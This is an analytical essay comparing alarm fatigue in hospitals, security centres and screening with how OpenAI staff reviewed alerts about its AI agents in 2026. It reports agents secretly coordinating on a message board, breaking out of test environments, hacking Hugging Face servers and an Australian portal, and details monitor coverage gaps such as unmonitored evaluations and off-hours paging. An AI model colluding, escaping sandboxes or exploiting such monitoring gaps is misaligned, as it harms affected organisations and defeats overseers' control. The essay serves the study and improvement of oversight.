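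This explanation calls for caution, partly because it is convenient for OpenAI, since failing to recognise something new is easier to forgive than ignoring something familiar. The behaviour may also have been less new than it sounds. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether those researchers knew this at the time or learned it only from the investigation in July and August. If they knew at the time, some people at OpenAI had seen a pattern, and the problem was that word of it did not reach those handling the incident. Otherwise, their account is not evidence of what staff recognised before the investigation.

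After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed records from a training run that had contributed to the main model. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed at about the same rate throughout the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Someone who only counted incidents would have seen little change. But OpenAI made this measurement too late for it to have reassured anyone in June.

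### Monitors that were not running

A chain-of-thought monitor, an AI system that reads another model's written reasoning and actions and flags suspect ones, might have spotted the agents' plans. According to its blog post, OpenAI used such monitors for most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not for the evaluations that led to the break-in.

All three alerts in June and July came from systems that detected side effects: a port sweep, an outage and unusual account activity. None came from reading what the agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues found that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were open about it in their reasoning. One agent that declined to take part described what it had found as "clearly infrastructure hacking".

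OpenAI reports no alert during those days. Staff can't become desensitized to alerts they never see, so missing monitors explain this part of the incident much better than anything about the staff. People also couldn't have made up for the missing monitors by reading the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose work they could only partly check.

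People had already seen the behaviour in May and June, so missing monitors don't explain what happened earlier. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors it used in its review with hindsight about this incident. Even if the estimate is accurate, the warning would have come almost two weeks after the alert of 27 June, and someone would still have had to decide to act on it.

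### Employees who asked for more monitoring

Months before the July break-in, at least two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 29 September 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

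The executives answered the warning and gave a reason for not acting on it, so the headline is not quite accurate. Their reply is the clearest evidence for any of the six explanations, because it is the only case in which someone at OpenAI is on record explaining why testing should continue. The warning also shows that at least some staff were not desensitized. They were alarmed enough to write to the top executives, who had different priorities. The red-teamers in China who learned that their managers didn't want serious findings were in a similar position.

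The reporters saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously. The article doesn't date the emails, so they may have come before the sighting in late May or been a reaction to it. The article also doesn't say whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have covered ExploitGym. If it would have, schedule pressure and missing monitors are parts of the same explanation, because executives turned down the monitoring to save time.

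OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised that it needed to move faster on security and had slowed some AI development. The article does not quote him directly answering questions about the emails.

It is less clear whether the schedule influenced the staff on duty on 27 June. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the break-in, so a release date was not an obvious reason to rush its tests. But OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, in the same evaluation. The restart on 7 July, only two days after staff found that agents had taken over a server, could equally reflect haste or a belief among staff that they had fixed the problem.

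Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI also had trouble getting a response. In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation told OpenAI about a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. Frenkel and colleagues report that the warning sat in the official reporting programme until one of the foundation's analysts wrote directly to friends at OpenAI and to its head of information security, all of whom responded. The people who could fix the flaw were willing to act once they heard about it, but the report was slow to reach them, much as news of the message board seems not to have reached the leaders in July.

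OpenAI reacted very differently to similar behaviour later that month. When its latest model got past new safeguards and reached the internet, the company paused training of its most advanced models. It then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. By then staff had seen far more bad behaviour by models than in May, so their response should have been weaker if exposure alone had dulled it. The change doesn't rule out earlier desensitization, because a shock can restore a habituated response and OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny. But executives were now willing to give up a release, whereas they had answered the earlier warning by pointing to the release schedule.

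## How staff at AI developers review alerts about model behaviour

When agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was not monitoring what they wrote. It now monitors every evaluation of its most advanced models and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so its staff have a steady supply of alerts to judge, like analysts in a security operations centre. Whether they could develop alarm fatigue depends on how many alerts reach them, how many are false, and what they have to do when they can't tell whether an alert is false.

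### From a model's reasoning to a person

People can't read everything the models write, so other AI systems read it first. In October 2026, OpenAI described four stages of screening, which use little computing power at the start and more later on:

1. Small programs called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal calculations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many problems as possible and accepts false alarms in return.
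2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
3. An AI investigator reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for cases that need intervention, and another for behaviour worth studying.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network logs and other records before anyone gets an alert.

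The investigator needs the whole history because single actions can mislead. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internally used model whose steps could each look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to follow whole sequences. Even an alert person would have had difficulty seeing the problem if she approved one step at a time.

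Screening in stages greatly reduces false alarms, but it also loses some real problems. Suppose each of the four stages passes on 95% of real problems and 10% of harmless activity. A human reviewer would then see only one in 10,000 harmless cases, but would also see only 81% of the real problems and have no way of knowing about the other 19%. This assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to make the same ones, fewer real problems are lost, but more false alarms get through.

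OpenAI partly guards against such losses by sending the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample won't catch most of the problems that the probes miss, so its main use is to show OpenAI what kinds of problems those are. Few of the hospitals that silenced alarms ran a similar check on what they had missed.

### How many alerts reach people

The best published alert counts come from an earlier monitor that OpenAI used on its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. None set off an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

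That is between six and seven moderate alerts a day, or about nine per working day. If there were 30 million sessions, one in 30,000 led to such an alert. OpenAI does not appear to have published how long a review takes or how many people share the work, so outsiders cannot calculate the real workload. The table shows what it would be under three assumptions.

| Time per alert | Total over five months | Full-time reviewers needed |
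|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 0.2 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 1.2 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 hours | 4.6 |

Five people could have reviewed the alerts even if each one took four hours. The monitors in San Francisco's intensive care units sounded more alarms for a single patient in an hour than the number of alerts OpenAI's two teams received in a day. Moderate alerts from coding agents were therefore too few to overload reviewers the way monitor alarms overload nurses, unless very few people reviewed them or the reviewers had a lot of other work.

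The figure of 1,000 leaves out any less severe alerts that people looked at. It also dates from before OpenAI extended its monitoring to so much of its training and evaluation, and there is no comparable count for the larger system. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks from 21 July and found that about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If the earlier count had a gap of the same size, closing it would have added only about 110 alerts, which is little extra work, though any of them could have been serious.

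Reviewers also need to know how many of their alerts are true, and the published figures are even less helpful on this. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teamers inside OpenAI who were deliberately provoking the agents. Such tests let a company check, without waiting for a real incident, whether its reviewers still recognise a serious case. But if most alerts are colleagues' exercises, reviewers may come to expect a harmless explanation, as the responders on 27 June may have done. A list of approved exercises would help if reviewers checked each alert against it.

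According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every session that employees reported separately, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees could report only what they had noticed, so it shows little about problems too subtle for them or the monitor to notice. OpenAI also tests its newer monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. It said that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, but it gave no detection rates and acknowledged that it had written the monitors' instructions with Sol in mind.

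OpenAI's reviewers can't directly remove the cause of an alert, as the nurses in Boston could by correcting an alarm limit or replacing an electrode. When a model's behaviour in training sets off a monitor, OpenAI doesn't lower the model's reward for it or remove the example, because a model punished for what its reasoning reveals may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the behaviour. The company tries to discourage bad behaviour through other parts of training. If those fail, reviewers may get repeated alerts about the same behaviour, all of them accurate.

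### A pause unless the alert is false

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for breaching a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

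On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody on duty thought there was enough reason to stop it. The August rule instead requires a good enough reason to let a run continue, so a responder who is still unsure after half an hour should now pause it.

The rule is also a sensible precaution against responders learning to discount alerts. A responder may correctly believe that most severe alerts come to nothing. If she only has to decide what is probably happening, that belief can justify ignoring an alert, even though it doesn't show that this particular alert is false. In signal detection terms, OpenAI has lowered the threshold for acting and no longer lets whoever is on duty choose it.

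Suppose staff receive 20 severe alerts in a month, of which two are real. In half an hour they can rule out 12 of the 18 false ones, but they remain unsure about the other six and both real ones. If they let training continue in all eight uncertain cases, they miss both real problems. If they pause training in all eight, they catch both but interrupt training needlessly six times. With three times as many false alerts, they would interrupt training needlessly 18 times to catch the same two problems, and researchers who kept losing training time would probably start to complain.

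Such complaints could weaken the rule without anyone changing its wording, because staff still have to decide what counts as conclusive. A responder who has ruled out 50 similar alerts may rule out the next one on much weaker evidence. The rule also covers only the alerts that the system ranks as most severe, so it may never be applied to a serious event that the system ranks too low.

Half an hour is also long enough for AI agents to do a lot. The agents in the July break-in posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about six days, or roughly 240 every 30 minutes. In August, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which no rule for human responders can provide. The company said it was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it paged did not respond.

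### The alert of 20 September 2026

The next serious alert showed how much depends on what happens after someone answers it. On Sunday 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. It was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives these times from OpenAI's account:

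| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model gets an answer from the outside chatbot |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises an alert at the highest priority |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert |
| 12:34 | The run ends |

The monitor took 12 minutes and the reviewer took three, and few hospitals or security teams in the studies described earlier were as fast. But under the August rule, staff should have paused the run by about 10:35 unless they had shown that the alert was false, and the run continued for another two hours. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic safety switch failed to go off, so staff had to end the run by hand.

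This response looks very different depending on which measure is reported. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the delay in its headline. Reports on OpenAI's October description of its monitoring, including The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, mention the quick alert and the quick start of the review but not how long it took to stop the run. Business Today adds, correctly, that the early alert let the team investigate while training was still under way, but training should have been on hold by then. As in the Swedish emergency departments, staff can confirm an alert quickly without having dealt with it.

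The reviewer answered the alert in three minutes on a Sunday, so she was still noticing alerts. The delay came between noticing and acting. She may have assumed that the automatic switch would end the run. She may have needed someone else's approval, although the August rules allowed the people paged to end an experiment. Or she may have decided that the attempt had failed, in which case staff could have followed the rule and still reached the wrong answer.

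The last possibility has some support. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Not all of them had received the expected severity rating. In some, the agent's failure to get the information it wanted had been taken as a sign that it hadn't got out of the isolated environment, although its requests had. The agent on 20 September also failed to find the blogger it was looking for, but it is unclear whether the same mistake was made that day, or whether people or AI reviewers made it in the other cases.

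If people did make this mistake, they confused whether the agent got out with whether getting out helped it. A rested person can make that mistake as easily as a tired one, and a clearer definition of a security breach would do more to prevent it than a lighter workload. A habit of discounting alerts could still have contributed if nearly all earlier alerts at the highest priority had been harmless.

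OpenAI's explanation focused on the network. NDTV Profit quotes a company statement that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second held on 20 September but apparently not in all the earlier cases. Neither covers how soon a run stops after an alert, which depended on staff. Mediafax reports that OpenAI was blocking the route the agent had used and reviewing its procedures for intervening.

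The company's later response was much stronger than its response that morning. OpenAI paused training for 11 days, ending on 1 October, according to the Tribune. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, describes this as the second such pause, after the security improvements that followed the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

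### Pages that staff no longer receive

False alarms have already changed how OpenAI alerts its staff. In its October description, OpenAI said that they prevented it from paging people around the clock for all the work it monitors. It now uses different arrangements for different kinds of work:

| Work under monitoring | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|
| Training of the most advanced models | At any hour |
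| Most other monitored work inside the company | During office hours |
| Internal use of Codex | Never, because paging is off |

The August report described round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts and did not limit it to training. By October, OpenAI seems to have narrowed that commitment, and the alert volume reported earlier may explain why. If each of the 1,000 moderate alerts from coding agents had paged someone, and the alerts had been spread evenly through the week, about five a day would have fallen outside a 40-hour working week. Few people could be woken that often, mostly for nothing, and still judge the next alert well.

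Switching off the pages protects staff from fatigue, but an alert raised on Friday evening may then wait more than 60 hours, until Monday morning. The alert of 20 September came at a weekend, as had the three in June and July. It concerned a training run, and alerts about training runs can still page staff at any hour, but two of the earlier alerts had led responders to a hacking evaluation. OpenAI's description leaves it unclear whether an alert about an evaluation of an advanced model would be treated as a training alert or have to wait until Monday.

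OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's belief that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents. But an alert could go unanswered for 30 hours over a weekend, and the replay tested only the monitors. No responder had to decide at night whether an agent in a hacking test was doing anything unusual.

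OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Currently, a run continues if nobody responds. The safeguard would complete the change that the August rule began, and it would work even if the responder was asleep. However, every unanswered false alarm would interrupt research, so false alarms would lead to lost training time instead of lost sleep. Staff tired of interruptions could also be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly just to keep a run going.

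OpenAI has largely taken its own reviewers out of the process when its models are used outside the company. When customers use its most capable cybersecurity models with tools, the monitoring system can pause a conversation automatically, and business customers can choose to receive alerts. OpenAI doesn't routinely pass these cases to its own staff. This keeps its reviewers' workload down, but may add to the queue for customers' security teams, many of which already have more alerts than they can read.

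### Incidents that surfaced weeks later

Staff found some incidents only when they went back through old records. Mediafax reported that on 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian health services portal and opened both public and private files. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident 54 days later, on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity. It told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September.

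Those two delays need different explanations. If no alert reached anyone in June, alarm fatigue can't explain the first 54 days, and the obvious remedy is better monitoring. Somebody at OpenAI knew about the case during the next 30 days. Staff may have needed that time to establish what the agent had opened, or they may have had other cases to handle first.

OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that its agents got past their security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. Some agents had used exposed passwords, and others had got around subscription barriers. The company expects its review to take several months, so its incident reviewers have a backlog of old cases to judge while new alerts keep arriving. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV Profit that the company was prioritising by severity as best it could and adding resources.

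## Where the comparison with AI safety staff holds and where it fails

An incident reviewer who dismisses an alert about a model makes much the same judgement as a nurse who puts off answering an alarm, but the two work under very different conditions. The table compares six jobs. A dash means the information isn't in the studies and company documents named so far.

| Job | Alerts per shift | Share that are true or need action | Time to decide | Learns the outcome? | Can stop the activity? | Cost of a false stop |
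|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | About 94 audible alarms per patient in 12 hours (San Francisco intensive care) | Under 1% to 36% | Minutes, with no fixed limit | Usually, at the bedside | Yes, by going to the patient | Less time for other patients |
| Prescriber | — (3.2 reminders per visit in New York) | About 9% of interaction alerts in one study | — | Seldom at the time | Yes, by changing the order | A patient may miss a useful drug |
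| Security analyst | Over 5,000 before filtering, at the busiest centres | About 0.01% at one large centre | — | Only if an attack comes to light | Varies; some can only notify a customer | Interrupted business |
| Red-teamer | None; she looks for bad output | Does not apply | — | Often not | Rarely; managers decide | Rework or a later release |
| Evaluator | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Incident reviewer at OpenAI | About 9 moderate alerts a working day, shared by two teams | — | 30 minutes for the most severe | — | Yes, for the most severe | Lost training time |

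The table has no data on evaluators, so anyone who claims that they suffer from alarm fatigue is guessing about the conditions that would produce it. Incident reviewers receive far fewer alerts than nurses. They have more in common with security analysts, because in both jobs real events are probably rare and people learn of their mistakes late.

The delay matters because people learn from outcomes. A nurse who goes to the bedside sees within minutes whether the alarm mattered, so she judges the monitor by many cases she has checked. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses an alert about a model may find out weeks later or never, so she may come to think such alerts are harmless mainly because nobody has told her otherwise.

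### Harmless failures from models that keep improving

The best argument for the comparison is that most bad behaviour in tests hurts nobody, so staff learn over many cases that they can safely ignore it. A model cheats on a task or tries to leave its test environment, someone investigates, and nothing comes of it. Meanwhile, the developer replaces the model with a more capable one.

Suppose reviewers see 200 escape attempts in the spring, all of them harmless. By the rule of three, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5% of such attempts cause harm. But this estimate applies only to similar models. The attempts may have been harmless because those models lacked the ability to carry them through. If a new model raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the expected number of successes in 200 attempts rises from 0.2 to 10, although each alert may look the same as before.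 A nurse's experience stays useful for much longer because the risk of death among a ward's patients doesn't rise fiftyfold between spring and summer.

The events before the Hugging Face break-in fit this pattern. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents used a Hugging Face user's token on 26 May to get onto the site, where they set up a program to relay their web requests and used it to search Google for a file they wanted. Anyone who noticed could reasonably have taken this for ordinary cheating. Less than seven weeks later, agents still looking for answers to their tasks took control of some of Hugging Face's servers.

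OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone understood the May activity at the time, so the case shows how a harmless record could mislead staff, but not that it did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also provides a counterexample. While staff were using a new model internally, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not captured, and it paused access to the model. Staff plainly hadn't stopped reacting to bad behaviour in general, but these failures were new, and people learn to discount familiar ones.

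Many AI safety staff have also had little time to learn this lesson for themselves. None of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed had done the work for more than four years, and most had started much more recently. They could still pick up the attitude from colleagues, as the resident in San Francisco did. A developer could guard against this by treating each new model as having no safety record, so that staff don't take 200 harmless attempts by the previous model as evidence that the new one is safe.

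### Searching on purpose, with time and expertise

Several differences between the jobs weaken the comparison. An alarm interrupts a nurse's work, but a red-teamer is looking for harmful outputs and so has good reason to notice them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports laboratory searches in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Pendse and colleagues also list hypervigilance among the harms that red-teamers report, and this constant watchfulness is nearly the opposite of desensitization.

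This is a good reason to doubt that red-teamers stop noticing bad output, but a weaker reason to trust their ratings. A red-teamer probably gets credit for finding a new kind of failure and little for the fortieth example of an old one, so she may stop recording the old kind even if it has become more dangerous.

Evaluators can usually study a transcript without an alarm sounding and return to it the next day. Radiologists who read screening mammograms work in a similar way, and they still miss cancers they are able to see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists read the images in batches, hours or days after the scan. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after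 this phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session.

| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clinical work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint to see. But Evans and colleagues couldn't keep all other conditions the same. In the laboratory, flagging a healthy woman's mammogram did not lead to a needless follow-up, which may have made the radiologists more willing to flag doubtful cases.

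Even people who have time may not use it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which, when targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that no target was there. Evaluators may not have much time, either. Wijk and colleagues, for example, had only six days at OpenAI.

A better answer to the worry about desensitization is that experience can improve judgement as well as dull it. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who read mammograms routinely found 85% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 34% of the healthy cases, while the other seven found 84% and wrongly flagged 44%. These rates give a d′, which measures how well readers distinguish cancers from healthy cases, of about 1.45 for the routine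 readers and 1.15 for the others. The routine readers should have done worse if repetition had dulled them.

But about 15% of the mammograms in that test showed cancer, so it is weak evidence of how experts do when cancers are rare. The routine readers may also have been better to begin with. Together, the two mammogram studies suggest that people can get better at a task and still miss rare cases.

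Organisational causes are the most serious challenge to the comparison. OpenAI executives answered a request for more monitoring by pointing to the release schedule, and leaders did not know what other teams had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff on duty had investigated the alert before they decided on 27 June that the evaluation did not need to stop. There is documentary evidence of haste and poor communication, but no equally direct evidence of desensitization.

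Part of the reason is that discussions of schedules survive in emails, while a gradual change in someone's judgement leaves no record unless an employer measures it. The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Ren and colleagues cite research on technology companies where pressure to launch products makes it personally risky to raise an ethical concern. If managers carry on after every warning, staff may conclude that warnings make no difference, even if every warning was correct. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, except that staff lose trust in managers' response rather than in the alerts.

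### Which explanation fits which job

Learned discounting fits incident reviewers best. They judge alerts from a system they know raises false alarms, some alerts come from colleagues' exercises, and reviewers may seldom hear about the ones they got wrong. The rarity of real incidents probably affects them too. Overload would be a poor explanation for any desensitization among staff reviewing the nine or so moderate alerts a day from OpenAI's coding agents, but a much better one for staff who have months of old incidents to work through while new alerts arrive.

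The most likely problem for evaluators is that they stop searching too soon. An evaluator who finds that a model cheated has a complete and familiar explanation for a strange transcript, and may not read on to see what else the model did. If cheating is common and usually harmless, evaluators could also start to discount it, which would add to the problem.

Red-teamers are the group most likely to become numb to harmful outputs and to judge each output against the worst they have seen. Both can happen without false alarms. But a red-teamer's reports may also become milder because her manager dislikes bad news.

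Simple habituation is the least likely explanation for any desensitization in all three jobs, because transcripts vary much more than the sound of a monitor does. Staff might still habituate to the format of an alert if every case arrives as the same page with the same label.

### Remedies and their dangers

Fewer and better alerts should help wherever discounting is the problem, and OpenAI may be able to use its data to choose them. ExploitGym, the hacking test, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the break-in. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could give priority to alerts from unsolved tasks without reading what the agents wrote. However, this rule is based on one incident and could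 miss another that starts elsewhere.

AI triage carries a larger risk because it decides which cases people see. Like filters that learn from doctors' or analysts' past decisions, it may hide behaviour that staff wrongly consider harmless, and they will then have no reason to change their minds. Staff may also lose their sense of how models normally behave, which they need to recognise unusual behaviour. Having a person read a random sample of the rejected cases is worthwhile but slow. If one rejected case in 10,000 is serious, someone who reads 20 a day will find one every 500 working days on average.

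Severity grades let staff give rare, serious cases more attention than common, minor ones. OpenAI is drawing up a list of escalation triggers that includes attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. With such a list, the message board that responders found on 27 June should have led to escalation whatever they thought of the port sweep. But staff can also take a low grade as permission to ignore an alert. If they leave low-grade alerts until Monday, they may get to a serious case that was graded low later than they would in an ungraded queue.

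Rotation should help with numbness, and with habituation if there is any, but it will do little about discounting, as with security analysts. Rotation also disperses knowledge, which could make gaps like those between OpenAI's teams more common unless staff leave good records.

Fresh reviewers and outsiders may not notice more than existing staff do, even though fresh reviewers have not had time to become desensitized and outsiders have less reason to worry about a release date. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment in which, if one searcher missed a target, a second tended to miss it too. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of serious cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 9% of cases, but if they tend to miss the same ones, that share could be as high as 30%. Newcomers also lack context. According to The Decoder, METR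 wants outside investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. Without that access, a fresh reviewer mostly sees what the company's staff chose to show her.

Stopping by default is the only one of these remedies that should work whichever explanation is right, because it doesn't rely on the reviewer being alarmed. However, false stops interrupt work, which gives staff a reason to dismiss alerts quickly. A stop can also become a formality, as in early July, when OpenAI restarted its evaluations without understanding why the agents kept looking for ways out. It would help if whoever approves a restart had to explain what caused the behaviour, and not just confirm that engineers had fixed the flaw.

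### What planted cases have shown in screening

Airports routinely check whether screeners still notice rare threats. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these threats must stop screening until they have retrained and passed a test.

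*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats, in line with the roughly 80% to 90% found in earlier studies. But the projected images are often unconvincing. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of them and judged 34% to have a visible flaw or to show something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners can therefore score well by learning to spot bad editing, without getting better at finding real threats.

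A high score on planted images is therefore weak evidence that a screener will catch real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure and the 88% must come from very different tests, and neither gives the true detection rate for real weapons. The hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%.

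Planted cases also change the behavior they measure. They make threats more common and give screeners feedback that real work almost never provides, and both should make screeners more willing to report a threat. Airports want this effect, but the score then measures how screeners perform when they know the next image may be a test.

Chen and Howe examined whether this effect could replace a second reader in breast screening. In their laboratory experiments, young adults searched for a target that appeared in 4% of images. In one procedure, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. In the first experiment, people given the extra images searched for an average of 23 seconds before deciding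 that an image had no target, compared with 14 seconds for the others.

In the second experiment, which used more realistic pictures, planting targets increased both hits and false alarms, while sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. However, the comparison was with two readers rather than one, so planting did about as well as a second reader for the same total work. They also cite studies of baggage screeners and of staff who check cervical smears in which short bursts of common targets did improve sensitivity. In other experiments, the effect of a burst wore off within a few dozen images, so an employer couldn't rely on an annual exercise.

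### How to test people who review models

An AI developer could combine the best features of these methods. Evans and colleagues included as many healthy cases as cancers, which let them count false alarms as well as misses. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case, and the system revealed one only when someone tried to file a final abnormal report. Similarly, a developer could reveal that an alert was planted only after the reviewer orders a stop, but before the training run ends. Training would lose no time, and the reviewer would have to treat every alert as real until she had decided.

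The planted cases should enter the monitoring system before any AI screening, so that the test also covers cases that never reach a person. They would need regular replacement, because reviewers may recognise a transcript from last year's model as easily as a badly edited image of a gun. Someone outside the review team would also have to keep them off any list of approved exercises.

A small team would need to plant about 60 serious cases in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70% in the share it catches. At the rate of about nine real alerts per working day, planting two cases a week would make them about 4% of all alerts, and comparing the two periods would take more than a year. Planting cases more often would give an answer sooner, but it would also make serious cases seem common, and people miss the fewest serious cases when they seem common.

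If the team did find more misses, it could change one thing at a time to find out why:

| Change | Explanation that predicts fewer misses |
|---|---|
| Remove false alerts and tell staff so | Learned discounting |
| Change the layout of alerts, or give staff a week away | Habituation |
| Reduce the workload | Overload |
| Plant serious cases more often | Rarity |

A quicker test would be to have staff re-rate transcripts they rated in the past, with the dates and original ratings hidden and new transcripts mixed in. If they rate the old transcripts as less serious the second time, they could be desensitized, or they may have learned that the behaviour really is minor. Ratings from people who have never seen the transcripts would help to distinguish between these explanations.

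Hindsight can bias such a test. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer of the old images knows that the woman later had cancer. Anyone at OpenAI who now rates a transcript from May or June 2026 knows about Hugging Face, and will probably find the transcript more alarming than they would have at the time.

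The ratings should also be confidential. If a red-teamer privately rates an output 8 out of 10 but calls it minor in her report, her judgement is intact and the problem lies with whoever reads the report.

Comparing newcomers with veterans on the same cases takes only a few days, and the mammogram study with 28 radiologists is a good model. Counting both misses and false alarms would show whether veterans have a higher threshold or lower sensitivity. But the people who found the work hardest may have left, and many teams have few veterans to compare. A better test would give new reviewers a set of cases in their first week and equally difficult cases every few months afterwards, and would include the results of those who leave.
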